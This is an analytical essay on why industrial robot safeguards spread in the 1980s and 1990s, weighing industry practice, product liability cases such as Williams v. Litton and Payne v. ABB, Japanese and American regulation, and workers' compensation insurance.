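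The quality of the safeguards depended heavily on money and expertise. The car maker and the plastics factory had both and developed the best safeguards. A car-parts supplier with few engineers and no safety officer left its safeguards to the outside companies that installed its robots. One of its cells had a fence with a gate that was neither interlocked nor locked. A small arc-welding factory did even less. Most of its robots stood behind curtains against the welding flash, and its one fenced cell had a section that swung open to leave a gap four metres wide. Its safety officer, who was also the work-study engineer, usually did not see plans for new equipment before it arrived. For part of 1983 the factory put young temporary workers on the robots with rudimentary training. Jones found that the robot operators there were more exposed to arc-eye, a painful burn from the flash, than the manual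 welders were, even though the robots were supposed to take people away from welding hazards.

Even good equipment did not always stay in use. On the arc-welding line with the steel fence, opening a door cut the power to everything but the robots, so maintenance workers could not diagnose some faults or make some adjustments. They began using "fiddle keys" to open the doors without stopping the line. The safety engineer forbade the keys, and when that failed he introduced a permit that let workers inside a running system if a colleague stood by an emergency stop. Often nobody did, and in some places the buttons were too far away to allow it. Jones thought the permit only legitimised what the workers were already doing.

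At the car-parts supplier, cables to several interlocks wore out, and staff bypassed the interlocks to keep production going. Machines then ran out of sequence and collided. The supervisors who were supposed to enforce the safety rules also cleared most of the jams, so they broke the rules most often. A turntable once knocked a worker off his feet, apparently because someone had started the system without realising he was inside.

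The aircraft maker planned carefully and wrote a safety booklet, but it ran its robots for months before the safeguards were complete. One cell had gate interlocks for a time, but workers bypassed them. Yellow and black stripes on the floor marked the arm's reach without including the tool on its end. An "abort button" meant for emergencies sent the arm at high speed through a space where the operator might be standing. The company removed the button after a test revealed this.

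Concern for output therefore gave firms a reason to keep people away from a running robot, but also a reason to let someone in without stopping it. The reason to let someone in was strongest where a gate stopped more machinery than the job required. Safeguards could also reduce output themselves. At the plastics factory, which relied on them most, faulty safety devices caused most of the problems with the robot cells. Jones concluded that hardware worked best alongside training and sensible working procedures, and the two factories with the best equipment had also made the most effort with their workers.

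British law also already required factories like these firms' to guard dangerous machinery. Government inspectors advised the plastics factory on its cells, and inspectors and the workers' safety committee pressed the arc-welding plant to close gaps in its fencing. The study is good evidence that production engineers had their own reasons to guard robots, but it cannot show what they would have done without that law.

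### Whether the standard was a shield against lawsuits

A sceptic could accept that industry wrote the standard and still doubt its motives. A robot maker that expects injured workers to sue would want an official document to point to, preferably one it helped to write. On this view, the committee was responding to the courts, so lawsuits indirectly produced the standard.

Fryman's account gives this objection some support. Describing how the 1999 committee thought about expense, he wrote that a sound safety programme would look like a good investment compared with the cost of litigating a serious accident. The retrofit compromise is also consistent with the objection. The committee exempted old robots, which are the maker's product, but asked employers to improve old cells. The lighter duty therefore went to robot makers, who had more to fear in court because workers' compensation shields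 most employers from suits.

But the compromise has a simpler explanation, which is that a fence is easier to change than a robot arm. Makers also had to redesign their new robots within two years. A detailed standard can protect a company that complies, but it can also hurt one whose product falls short. A committee that wanted only legal cover would have done better with something short and vague. The 15-page standard of 1986 fits that description more closely than the 75-page standard of 1999, which includes weights, response times and duplicate circuits.

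The British factories provide another, though imperfect, check because British workers could sue their own employers. Several of the companies kept accident records partly to defend themselves against claims or prosecutions. The large car maker filed its records by the injured person's name, which would help with a claim but made it hard to see which machines repeatedly injured people. Jones found a manager from headquarters visiting to assess the company's possible liability at only one factory, the small arc-welding shop, which had some of the weakest safeguards in the study. The company was concerned about liability, but the factory had few engineers and little money to act on that concern.

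## The case that lawsuits drove the change

Unlike the British workers in Jones's study, most American workers could not sue their employers, so a lawyer who wanted more than workers' compensation for a client had to blame the machine. The companies that designed robots therefore had the most to fear from a jury, and in August 1983 a Michigan jury awarded $10 million over a single death.

The argument is stronger if it also draws on the similar suits that makers of other factory machinery were already defending. In his 1987 opinion in the Williams case, Sullivan discussed a 1978 decision about a screw conveyor that had caught someone's arm. The maker said it had designed a protective cover but the employer had insisted on doing without it. For *Designing safer products*, Eads and Reuter (1983) interviewed product safety officials at major manufacturers to study how firms were responding to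 product liability law and regulation. The research organisation RAND published the study in the year of the verdict. Large companies therefore already had staff responsible for product safety, and a robot maker did not need a robot case to learn that it could be sued.

### Williams v. Litton

Sandra Williams, Robert's widow, sued on behalf of his estate. She alleged that Litton was negligent in designing, making and supplying the storage system, and in failing to warn her husband of foreseeable dangers. She also alleged strict liability and breach of warranty, including the implied warranty, a promise about a product's fitness that the law reads into a sale. Before the trial, Litton brought Ford into the case, asking the court to make Ford repay anything Litton had to pay.

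The jury deliberated for two and a half hours, according to the Computer History Museum. On 9 August 1983 it found Litton liable for negligence and breach of implied warranty. A Litton spokesman called the damages "totally excessive" and denied that the equipment was at fault, the Associated Press reported in The Michigan Daily.

Neither of the later appeal opinions identifies the safeguard the jury thought Litton should have supplied. Other makers could learn from the newspapers that a death might cost $10 million, but not whether an interlock, a warning horn or a better manual would have protected Litton from liability.

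In January 1984, news reports put the award at $15 million. Both appeal opinions give the verdict as $10 million and do not mention the larger figure. The extra $5 million may have been interest, which courts often add to a judgment to cover the years a case has taken, but this is unconfirmed. Litton paid neither sum, because the two sides settled. Their agreement stated that Litton did not admit negligence, breach of warranty or the propriety of the verdict. The Michigan Supreme Court later wrote that Litton had "settled for less", without giving the amount.

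Litton then tried to recover the money from Ford. It argued that Ford's promises about training and the lockout system had created an implied contract of indemnity, which required Ford to repay Litton for any damages caused by breaking those promises.

The Court of Appeals rejected this in 1987. Michigan allowed this kind of indemnity only to a company that was free of active fault. Litton could not recover either way, because if it was free of fault, it should have won the original trial and Ford would have had nothing to repay, and if it was at fault, Ford owed it nothing. Sullivan added that most manufacturers would be in the same position. Their duty not to sell defective products is separate from the employer's duty to train and supervise, so they would be paying for their own negligence even if the employer had broken a promise to train its workers.

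The Michigan Supreme Court upheld that result in December 1989, almost eleven years after the death. Justice Levin's opinion distinguished between promising to do something and promising to pay for the consequences of not doing it. An employer could give up the protection of the workers' compensation law, but only in clear terms. Ford and Litton could both be expected to know about that protection, so Levin saw no reason to read a term into their contract that they had left out. The exclusive remedy rule also barred Litton from getting contribution, which is a share of the damages from another party at fault. Litton also asked the court to adopt a doctrine of comparative indemnity, but the court left any such change to the legislature.

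### Who had a reason to change what

If Litton's allegations were true, Ford had put an untrained man in the path of moving carts with the lockout off. Even so, Ford owed Litton nothing, and the exclusive remedy rule shielded it from a suit by the man's family. Ford therefore had little to fear from a court, although it decided who went into the store and when, while Litton had to defend itself before a jury even though it could have been hundreds of miles away at the time.

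One option for a maker in that position is to redesign the machine so that a careless employer does less harm, for instance by making the carts stop whenever someone opens a gate. The screw conveyor case gave makers a reason to prefer this. The 1978 court had let the conveyor's maker pursue the employer that refused the cover, but Sullivan's court declined to follow that decision. A Michigan maker that let a customer persuade it to omit a guard could now end up paying for the injury without any contribution from the customer.

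Warnings and training are cheaper, and they may help the maker in front of a jury, even though training did not stop the operator at the Michigan die-casting plant from walking into the robot's reach.

The maker can also change its contracts. After 1989, any lawyer advising a machine maker in Michigan would have wanted an express indemnity clause, because the court had said such a clause could protect even a maker that was itself at fault. The clause would put the cost of an accident on the employer, who can build a fence and keep people behind it, but it would also weaken the maker's reason to improve the arm. Ford could probably have refused to sign one, while a small shop might have signed and then been unable to pay.

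Liability may even have encouraged makers to supply less with each robot, since the "substantial change" test in section 402A made a company harder to sue if it sold only a bare arm.

The following example, with invented figures, shows how much depends on what makers really paid. Suppose that an interlocked gate adds $2,000 to the cost of each robot. The damages that the maker can expect to save by fitting it are:

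expected damages per robot = r × T × q × D

Here r is the yearly chance of a death that the gate would prevent, T is the robot's working life in years, q is the chance that a death leads to a payment, and D is the size of that payment. Let r be 1 in 20,000 and T be ten years. At that rate, the 6,300 robots in the United States at the end of 1982 would have had one such death about every three years, roughly in line with the American robot deaths of 1984 and 1986.

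If every death costs the maker $10 million, the expected damages are $5,000 per robot, more than twice the price of the gate. If only half of the families collect, and each settles for $2 million, the expected damages fall to $500, less than the gate's price. The maker breaks even when the average death costs it $4 million, counting the cases in which it pays nothing. An employer that expects a death to add $200,000 to its workers' compensation costs would save only $100 per robot, so on these figures it would need some other reason to buy the gate.

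The formula leaves out damage to the maker's reputation and legal fees, which the maker pays even when it wins. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) reported that for every dollar victims of product accidents receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi (2012) described his study with Joni Hersch of 29 product liability suits, which found that share prices fell when companies lost and also when newspapers reported pending suits. Counting either cost would strengthen the case for the gate. A design suit could also lead to more than one payment, because if a court finds one robot's design defective, workers injured by the same model elsewhere can use that finding to argue their own cases.

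### Payne v. ABB

Michael Payne operated a robot cell at Superior Industries in Fayetteville, Arkansas, where an ABB robot helped make aluminium car wheels. On the evening of 27 September 1994 he told his co-workers to take a break and stayed in the cell. When one of them came back, the robot's gripper had trapped him against a wheel that was inside a drilling machine. He died on 29 September.

Helen Payne, who administered his estate, sued ABB for negligence and strict liability. She lost without a trial in *Payne v. ABB Flexible Automation, Inc.* (1997), a ruling by the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Arkansas.

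Her evidence was five admissions by ABB. Two were about this robot, which did not meet the definition of slow speed in the 1992 edition of R15.06, the industry's own standard, and had no presence-sensing device to detect a person coming near. The other three were that a programming error could make a robot move unexpectedly, that a robot could move at high speed after a pause if programmed to, and that signals from connected equipment could change a robot's movements without warning. The Japanese accident studies of 1982 had already described most of these problems.

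The court thought none of this evidence could support a verdict. The departure from the standard concerned slow speed, but the evidence showed that the robot had been running in its "100% speed test mode". The admissions about programming errors, pauses and outside signals described what robots in general could do. Helen Payne had no evidence that a programming error had caused this accident, that this robot was connected to other equipment, or that its program contained a fast movement after a pause.

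The missing sensor was her strongest argument. Arkansas law allowed a jury to consider the absence of a safety device. She could have strengthened the claim with proof that the industry commonly used such sensors, or with an expert's opinion that the robot was dangerous without one, but she offered neither. Her side filed no sworn statements, although it had received 23 extra days to respond.

The ruling therefore does not show that the robot was well designed. The suit never addressed whether the controls should have let the arm run at full speed with a man inside the cell, which may have been the most important design question. Superior's safety guidelines set a limit of 25 per cent of full speed, but it was up to the worker to follow them.

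The case shows how hard it is to prove a defect after a death that nobody saw. Supervisors, technicians and engineers from Superior and ABB wrote the fullest account of the accident. They named Payne's inattention as the primary factor, because he had entered the cell without locking it out and had run the robot at full speed. They may be right, but both companies had an interest in blaming him. OSHA had cited Superior for removing safety devices from the cell and letting employees into the robot's immediate area, but it withdrew the citation and waived the penalty when Superior agreed to correct the violations. ABB ultimately paid no damages in the suit.

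### How other robot suits ended

Many other plaintiffs lost, as Payne's estate did. Hubbard, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, found in the survey *Sophisticated Robots* (2014) that workers' suits against the makers of industrial robots had generally failed. In *Bynum v. ESAB Group* (2002), for example, the Michigan Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict for the defendant. In *Provenzano v. Pearlman* (2008), a plaintiff who had lost a suit against a robot's maker sued the law firm that had handled it. The plaintiff had evidence that the robot violated ANSI standards, but the federal court in New York held that this was not enough to support a malpractice claim.

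These two decisions came after fenced cells had become usual, so they cannot have caused the change. But they suggest that q, a maker's chance of having to pay, was well below one.

Published opinions leave out most settlements, so the amount robot makers paid is uncertain. Hubbard pointed out that plaintiffs' lawyers tend to take only cases with large damages at stake, which gives both sides reason to fear a jury. In *Hills v. Fanuc Robotics* (2010), a Louisiana employee sued several makers and sellers of a crate-stacking robot, and the court had to consider whether the jury could hear about a settlement with another maker. The appeal opinions in the Williams case mention a settlement only because Litton later pursued Ford. A maker's own lawyers would have known about many payments that never appeared in a law report.

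Hubbard suggested that plaintiffs also lost because factories are controlled settings where safe designs are easy to adopt. If so, they may have lost because most robots were already reasonably safe. Liability could have brought about that safety, but plaintiffs would have been just as likely to lose if engineers had made robots safe for other reasons.

Employers could sometimes be sued too, because in some states the exception for deliberate injury also covers an employer that deliberately exposes workers to a specific danger. Such suits over robots had only limited success. In *Delawder v. American Woodmark* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the exclusive remedy rule barred a claim over a robotic paint machine. A year later, in *Behurst v. Crown Cork & Seal*, a federal court in Oregon held that a jury could find the employer's conduct intentional. An employer that knowingly left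 a dangerous gap in a fence therefore ran some risk of being sued, though much less than the robot's maker did.

Calo's *What the Past of Robotics Law Says About Its Future* describes a broader search through hundreds of American cases, including tax, import and maritime disputes. In many of them, the result would probably have been the same if the machine had not been a robot. One example is a 1987 suit by a cameraman injured by a robotic lawnmower on the set of a Stephen King film. This supports the case that lawsuits drove the change in one respect, because if judges treated a robot like any other machine, robot makers could learn what to expect from decades of suits over presses and conveyors.

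Lawsuits may also have influenced design through the industry's voluntary standard, R15.06. Hubbard explained that courts treat a private standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence of reasonable design. In practice, a plaintiff has great difficulty persuading a jury that a product is defective if it meets the standard, and a much easier time if it does not. That gave makers a reason to follow R15.06. Payne's case limits this argument, because a departure from the standard did not harm ABB when nobody could connect that departure to the accident, though few design engineers could have counted on this in advance.

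### What liability did to design in other industries

The best evidence on how product liability affects design comes from industries with far more accidents and lawsuits than robotics. *Overview and Perspectives* (Jones and Hunziker, 1994) introduces a National Academy of Engineering volume on chemicals, cars, pharmaceuticals, commercial aviation and general aviation (mostly small private aircraft). Engineers and executives from these industries generally agreed that good business practice, public trust, competition and regulation did more than fear of lawsuits to drive their safety innovations.

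Liability reportedly changed how engineers worked. Almost all of the industries kept more careful records of design decisions, and authors from general aviation and the car industry mentioned overdesign, adding extra strength or features as a defence against lawsuits. One general aviation engineer said that legal documents and defence work sometimes took up 20 per cent of engineering staff time. The chemical company DuPont decided to stop supplying materials for medical devices unless it was involved in their design.

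These witnesses worked for companies that were often sued, so they had reason to play down the benefits of lawsuits and stress the costs. Jones and Hunziker themselves called the evidence anecdotal.

Studies of aviation, vaccines and road deaths, however, show little sign that liability improved safety. According to Polinsky and Shavell, the general aviation industry's spending on defending and paying claims rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Fatal accident rates had been falling for years, and they fell more slowly after liability increased. Suits against makers of the vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from about two a year in the late 1970s to 217 a year in the mid-1980s, while the vaccine stayed essentially the same. John Graham found no measurable effect of liability on American road deaths from 1950 to 1988.

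Graham's five case studies of vehicle safety problems are more informative about robots, because they follow particular designs. They include the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, the roll bar of a Jeep and the slow adoption of airbags. He concluded that liability was not necessary for any of the improvements, since regulators and worried customers would eventually have brought them about. But he thought liability might have been enough to produce some of them, or at least to bring them sooner. Even bringing them sooner would matter, because a safety fence put around a robot five years earlier saves the people who would have died in those five years.

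Polinsky and Shavell limited their scepticism to products such as cars and drugs, which sell widely and attract attention from the press and regulators. They expected liability to be more useful for products with smaller sales, and a few thousand robots would surely count. They also argued that liability is more valuable when a company injures people who are not its customers, because market forces give it no reason to protect them. This suggests a stronger case for liability with robots, since the employer buys the robot and the worker it crushes had no say in the purchase. However, the largest buyers were companies such as General Motors, which had its own engineers and robot safety standards. Liability probably had the most to add when a small firm without that expertise bought a robot.

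The amount of liability matters too. Viscusi reported that in his work with Michael Moore, low liability costs went along with more research on new products, while very high costs went along with less. Industries whose technology was changing quickly also had higher liability costs relative to their sales, though he was cautious about which caused which. One study of general aviation, cited by Polinsky and Shavell, found that strict liability raised the accident rate because it depressed sales of new aircraft and people flew older, more dangerous ones. Lawsuits could similarly lead factories to use older robots if they made new ones more expensive. The die-casting plant where a man died in 1984 had bought its Unimate used.

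*Product Liability, Punitive Damages, Business Decisions and Economic Outcomes* (1998), a law review article that RAND reprinted, called the American system "haphazard as a deterrence mechanism". The two robot cases fit that description. Litton lost a $10 million verdict over a storage machine, although it said it had supplied a lockout. ABB won without a trial, although its robot departed from the industry's standard and had no sensor.

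The most direct evidence for the lawsuit explanation would be a robot maker's memo, drawing or service bulletin attributing a redesign to a lawsuit. The Williams and Payne opinions contain no such document, and the National Academy of Engineering volume did not cover robot makers. The absence of a document would be stronger evidence against the explanation if companies had been free to write one. Car engineers told the Academy that they felt constrained even in discussing safety improvements, because a plaintiff's lawyer could present a new design as an admission that the old one was defective. A robot maker that added an interlock because of a lawsuit would have had good reason to record a different motive.

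## The case that government investigation and rules drove the change

A robot maker that feared lawsuits had reason not to disclose why it changed a design, and the factories that used robots often disclosed just as little. Japan's large car plants had installed robots early, had seen many of them malfunction, and had fairly thorough safeguards by 1982. But Kawaguchi and colleagues wrote that these plants had not published their malfunctions or accidents, and that without any rules on robots, each factory had to judge for itself what was safe.

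Government investigators could enter a plant after a death, and their job included publishing what they learned. The case for their influence is that they turned single deaths into design advice for every factory and, in Japan, into law. The dates support this case. Japan's robot rules took effect on 1 July 1983, more than five weeks before the Williams verdict and almost three years before the first edition of R15.06. NIOSH published its alert on the Michigan die-casting death eighteen months before that edition.

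### Japan's inquiry and the 1983 ordinance

The labour standards bureau for Hyōgo, the prefecture where Urada died, investigated his death before the authorities announced it. According to press reports, the bureau concluded that workers were not familiar enough with the robots and that the robots were not sufficiently regulated. Japan's safety ordinance, which sets out employers' duties in detail, had no section on robots. Accident reports had no category for robots either, so Kawaguchi and colleagues suspected that many robot accidents had been counted under other powered machines.

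In July 1982 the labour ministry ran a national survey with a sample of 190. It found six robot accidents in 1981, including Urada's, and in five of them the arm had touched the worker, according to Fujimori. There were few robots at the time, so even six accidents could justify new rules. In a Swedish survey that Kawaguchi and colleagues cited, about 270 robots caused 15 injuries in 30 months, or one a year for every 45 robots. Presses, the machines with the most accidents in Japan, caused one a year for every 50 presses. The researchers cautioned that conditions in the two countries differed.

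Their own study, which the ministry's safety institute published in December 1982, looked at how robot accidents could happen. They divided the work around a robot into eight kinds, from installation to repair, and listed the ways each could injure someone. They also drew a fault tree, which starts with an accident and traces back the events that could have led to it, separating those that must happen together from those that are alternatives.

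For a waiting robot to crush someone, a person must be within its reach and the arm must start. The arm can start because someone presses a button, a part trips a switch, another machine sends a signal or a circuit fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of these has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening during a visit. Guarding the start button lowers the risk from 4 to 3 in 100,000, but cutting the power before going in removes nearly all of it. A worker who is teaching the robot needs the power on, so the remaining options are to slow the arm, keep other people away from the controls and put a stop button within the worker's reach.

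The ordinance that the ministry issued on 20 June 1983 used many of the same measures. Fujimori describes its main provisions, as do Nakayama, Matsuo and Saito in *Labor Law*, a review of that year's Japanese legislation:

| Provision | What the employer had to do |
|---|---|
| Article 36, items 31 and 32 | Give special training to people who teach, inspect, repair or adjust a robot within its reach |
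| Article 150-3 (teaching) | Set rules on procedure, arm speed, signals between workers and restarting; make sure the worker or a supervisor can stop the robot; keep everyone else from operating it |
| Article 150-4 (normal running) | Put up a fence or railing, or take other measures, wherever contact with the robot could endanger someone |
| Article 150-5 (inspection and repair) | Stop the robot and lock its start switch or post a notice; if it has to run, take precautions like those for teaching |
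| Article 151 (checks before teaching) | Check the cable coverings, the arm's movement, the brakes and the emergency stop, and repair any fault |

Employers already had to stop ordinary machines for cleaning and repair. The teaching rules were a bigger change because they dealt with people who had to work beside a live machine. Kawaguchi and colleagues had pointed out that the existing ordinance could not be applied to some kinds of robot work. Their institute belonged to the ministry that wrote the new rules, so their study probably influenced the rules, but this is unconfirmed.

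Fujimori ties the rules directly to Urada's death. He writes that the general rules on machinery could not have prevented more accidents like it, so the ministry had to add new rules. No document this explicit supports the lawsuit explanation. Nakayama and colleagues thought the ministry had acted "belatedly", but it acted within two years, and Williams's family waited four and a half years for a verdict.

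The fence rule was weaker than it sounds, because a ministry notice of 28 June 1983 let employers use light beams or pressure mats instead, or post someone to keep people out. A rope or chain was also enough if it had a no-entry sign and the employer made sure workers knew the rule. The Michigan die-casting plant, which had a rail and had warned its operator, might have come close to complying.

The ordinance also imposed no duties on robot makers. Japanese law required makers of boilers and cranes to get permission before building them, and the finished machines had to pass an inspection, but robots needed neither. In September 1983 the ministry added advisory technical guidelines on choosing, installing and using robots. Kawaguchi and colleagues had criticised makers for leaving safety to users, yet the new duties fell on users. Almost thirty years later, *Proposal of Revision of Regulations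 Based on Labour Accident Analysis* (Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues, 2012) still recommended that makers, or the companies that build robot cells, be required to inform users about remaining risks. It also found that the ordinance no longer matched Japan's technical standards.

The rules may have changed little at the large car plants, which already had good safeguards, but they probably mattered more in factories without that experience. Employers seem to have taken the fence rule seriously, because decades later they were still unsure whether it let people work alongside a robot of more than 80 watts. In December 2013 Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare settled the question by allowing employers to leave out the fence if a recorded risk assessment found no danger.

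Japanese findings also reached other countries. An American government service issued a translation of the labour ministry's February 1983 report on robot accidents, which Sanderson and colleagues later cited. According to the Los Angeles Times, the International Labour Organization (ILO) cited the 1981 death and blamed most accidents on human error, but also urged designers to build in protection against people and robots straying into each other's space. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), by contrast, cites Japanese investigations that attributed more than half of robot accidents to control-circuit faults and less than 20 percent to human error. It concludes that careful behaviour cannot prevent accidents that begin with such faults.

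### From a coroner's report to a federal alert

The coroner's report on the 1984 death in Michigan reached NIOSH through the Consumer Product Safety Commission's Medical Examiner and Coroner Alert Project, even though an industrial robot is not a consumer product. Coroners took part in the project voluntarily. According to CDC, the medical examiner also asked NIOSH to investigate. If the coroner had not sent in a report, the case might have ended with the state's own inspection.

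The NIOSH team stressed to the company and to state officials that it had come to do research. It interviewed managers, operators, the man who had found the victim, the foreman on duty, the local union president, the rescue crews and the city dispatcher. These interviews let the team reconstruct both the accident and the failed attempts to free the victim.

In its December 1984 alert, NIOSH made seven design recommendations, some of which went well beyond the mistakes at this plant. It called for interlocked gates, backup sensors, and barriers to stop anyone getting between a robot and a post. It warned that a robot often needs more room than the person it replaces, which matters when a company adds one to an existing production line. It also recommended good lighting, floor markings and remote diagnostic instruments, so that workers could trace most faults from outside the robot's reach.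 If someone did have to go in, a second worker should stand ready to switch the robot off, but the Michigan operator had nobody doing this.

NIOSH published the alert within five months of the accident, much faster than the Williams suit moved. The alert was also more useful to an engineer because it described particular safeguards, which neither appeal opinion in the Williams case did. It could help small companies that fitted used robots into old production lines. Sanderson and colleagues thought such companies were likely to pay less attention to written safety procedures than large employers with more resources.

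It is harder to tell how many factories followed the advice. OSHA's *Robotics* web page still lists the alert beside a technical manual from 2021, but the listing is weak evidence that any factory acted on it.

The government investigators drew on industry's work. In their 1986 article, Sanderson and colleagues cited a confidential draft of the American industry standard and the British trade association's 1982 guidance. A factory that put up a fence on NIOSH's advice may therefore have been following advice that came partly from industry.

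### Why federal investigators left out the Williams case

Williams died in 1979 in the same state as the 1984 accident, and in August 1983 newspapers reported the $10 million verdict as a case of a man killed by a robot. Sanderson and colleagues still called the 1984 accident the "first publicly documented" robot-related death in the United States, and a year later OSHA called it the "first identified" one.

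The investigators may have left Williams out because they did not count the storage machine as a robot. Definitions varied widely at the time. In its study of the robot industry, begun in 1983, the U.S. International Trade Commission left out fixed-sequence machines, which repeat a set order of movements and are hard to reprogram. Japan counted these machines as robots, but the United States did not. This difference in definitions helps to explain why Kawaguchi and colleagues put the number of robots in Japan at more than 90,000, while the industry survey reprinted by OTA counted about a third as many.

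Litton's carts might or might not have counted as industrial robots, depending on the definition. Japan's 1983 ordinance covered machines with an arm and a memory device that moved the arm automatically, so it might well have applied to them. The American trade definition required a robot to perform a variety of tasks, and OSHA still uses that wording in *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, a chapter of its technical manual. The chapter has an appendix on "other robotic systems" that the chapter itself does not cover.

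If NIOSH had considered the Williams case and rejected it, however, its staff would probably have mentioned it. Sanderson and colleagues called for a universal definition of a robot so that agencies could count injuries and deaths properly, and a disputed death in the same state would have been an ideal example. CDC qualified its claim with the words "based on information available to NIOSH", which suggests NIOSH had no record of the case.

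The references in the 1986 article support this too. They include safety magazines, trade journals and research reports, but no newspapers or court records. The magazine article that supplied the four Japanese deaths appeared in July 1983, a month before the verdict. OSHA's records of robot accidents go back only to 1984, according to Robotics 24/7's *OSHA and Robotics*. The investigators therefore probably did not know about Williams. The unclear definition may have contributed, because an official who recorded his death in 1979 would have had little reason to classify it as a robot accident.

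If so, the verdict cannot have prompted NIOSH's alert, at least not directly. This weakens the popular story that the lawsuit drove the change, since the federal specialists most interested in robot deaths had apparently missed it. But it also counts against the government explanation, because Williams's death closely resembled several of the Japanese ones, and a federal inquiry in 1979 could have warned factories about the same danger five years before the alert.

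### Enforcement in the United States and Britain

American employers were free to ignore NIOSH's alert, and OSHA's guidelines of September 1987 did not change that. OSHA told its regional offices to give copies of the guidelines to their staff and make copies available to the public. It allowed inspectors to use R15.06 but did not order them to. States that enforced their own workplace safety laws did not have to respond, although OSHA encouraged them to hand out the guidelines or something similar.

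The guidelines brought together what investigators in different countries had learned. Two of the ten accidents they list closely match the conveyor and shaving-machine cases in the Japanese study, and another is the Michigan death. Two of their recommendations are relevant to that death. The first is that installers should not create places where a robot could trap someone against a fixed object, such as the safety pole at the die-casting plant. The second is that it should be possible to move each joint by hand without the robot's own power, which would have helped the co-workers who could not move the robot with its pendant.

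The general duty clause covers only recognized hazards, which gave this advice some legal weight. Once NIOSH had described the danger and industry had written a standard for it, an employer would have found it harder to argue that the danger was not recognized.

OSHA seems to have used this power sparingly against robot hazards, at least in recent years. At an industry event, OSHA reported that only two of its general duty citations from 2020 to 2022 referred to robot industry standards, and both followed deaths. OSHA has never replaced the clause with a robot rule like Japan's. *Friskier robots can be riskier robots*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, quoted OSHA's website as saying there were "no specific standards for the robotics industry".

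Robotics 24/7, another trade publication, argued that such a rule was hardly necessary because OSHA's records contained only 45 robot-related accidents and several of its general machinery rules already applied to robots. The first point is weak, because a low count could mean that robots were safe or that officials had filed accidents under other machines, as in Japan. The second is stronger, because an inspector who finds an unguarded robot can cite an ordinary machinery rule. The number of general duty citations therefore understates how much enforcement there was.

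Critics of OSHA could also point to Michael Payne's death at Superior Industries in 1994. OSHA's *Employee crushed to death by activated robot*, a short accident record that appears to describe his death, says the worker was bent over a wheel, holding the robot's controls, and apparently started the robot himself. It says OSHA opened its inspection on 28 August, a month before the accident date in the court's opinion, so one of the dates is probably wrong.

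OSHA dropped its citation against Superior in return for a promise to correct the cell where Payne had worked. The deal was a poor deterrent, because another employer that heard about it would have learned that it could remove safety devices and pay nothing if it promised to fix the cell after someone died. The deal also came only after a death and required nothing of other factories. But it may have done more than a fine to prevent a second accident at the same plant, while the family's suit against ABB produced no damages.

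OSHA imposed much heavier penalties in a later case. In June 2016 Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker at an Alabama car-parts plant, entered a robot station with three co-workers to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted and crushed her to death. OSHA issued 23 citations with penalties of more than $2 million, according to ISHN's *Temp worker crushed to death by robot*. Fenced cells had become common long before then, so these penalties cannot help explain the change.

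States could act too. In a case described by Michigan State University, Michigan's safety agency cited an employer under the state's own general duty provision for failing to protect workers in a robot cell. Workers there could not move the robot until someone who knew the code arrived from another shift. Their difficulty resembled the one at the die-casting plant in 1984, even though NIOSH had advised employers to teach workers to operate their robots and use the emergency stops.

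British inspectors could apply the general law on guarding machinery to robots without needing a special rule. The Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, reportedly also issued guidance on robots and ran a liaison group, but their effect is unconfirmed. The guarding law also applied in the factories where Jones found gaps in fences and workers bypassing interlocks, so a legal duty alone did not make a robot cell safe.

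## The case that insurers drove the change

Most American employers had far more money at stake with their insurers than with OSHA. *Risk and Responsibility*, a chapter of the US president's economic report for 1987, put workers' compensation benefits at about $20 billion a year and OSHA's fines at about $9 million. Insurers could also inspect a machine before it killed anyone, whereas NIOSH looked at the one in the die-casting plant only after a death.

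Insurers could have changed robot cells through the compensation premiums they charged employers and the engineers they sent to visit workplaces, or through the price of robot makers' liability policies. A compensation insurer that had paid an injured worker could also try to recover the money from the machine's maker.

### What one death does to a premium

*ABCs of Experience Rating*, a guide from the National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI), explains how an employer's record changes its premium. Most American states use NCCI's rating plan. Michigan, where Williams and the die-casting operator died, does not, but the plan's calculation still shows how experience rating works. The guide uses 2021 values, so the amounts in the 1980s would have been different.

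The insurer starts with an ordinary premium based on the employer's payroll and type of work, then multiplies it by a modifier:

M = (A + W × X + (1 − W) × Y + B) ÷ (E + B)

A is the first $18,000 of each claim, totalled over three years. X is the total of the rest, with each claim capped at $250,000. Y is what X would be for an average employer of the same kind, and E is that employer's total expected losses. W is a weight that grows with the employer's size, and B is a stabilising amount that keeps M close to 1.

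The guide's sample employer has expected losses of $176,190, a weight of 0.14 and a stabilising amount of $47,400. Its modifier is 1.00, so it pays the ordinary premium. If a robot kills one of its workers and the claim costs $500,000, only $250,000 of the claim counts. The first $18,000 enters the formula in full and the other $232,000 at 14 percent, for a total of $50,480. The modifier rises by this total divided by $223,590 (expected losses plus the stabilising amount), or about 0.23.

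On the sample employer's annual premium of $82,425, that comes to about $18,600 a year. The claim normally stays in the calculation for three years, so the death costs the employer about $56,000 in extra premiums, or a ninth of what the insurer paid. If the policy renews each January, a death in July doesn't affect the premium until about a year and a half later.

A small firm may pay no more for insurance after a death. In one of NCCI's examples, a state applies experience rating only to employers whose premiums average at least $6,000 a year. A workshop that paid $5,000 a year would still pay its industry's average rate after the death, even though the claim equalled a hundred years of its premiums. OTA noted that a small firm with a particularly bad record might have to join a pool of high-risk employers and pay more, but a small firm with a very good record generally got no discount.

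The largest firms generally insured themselves where state law allowed it, so they bore the whole cost. They made up less than 1 percent of companies but employed 10 to 15 percent of covered workers. Yet OTA cited one large firm's estimate that a death cost it $100,000, including indirect costs such as lost production, and that a permanent disability cost twice as much. The $10 million Williams verdict was a hundred times the firm's figure for a death and nearly 180 times the sample employer's extra premiums, though Litton settled for less.

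The formula also gives more weight to frequent injuries than to severe ones. Ten claims of $5,000 add $50,000 to the top line of the sample employer's calculation, while a single claim of $50,000 adds $22,480. NCCI's reason is that the number of accidents predicts future costs better than the size of any one claim, which depends partly on luck. For example, a death costs much more if the worker leaves a spouse and three children than if he has no dependents. This is a sensible way to set premiums, but it gives an employer more reason to prevent frequent hand cuts than a rare death by crushing.

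### What insurers gained from prevention

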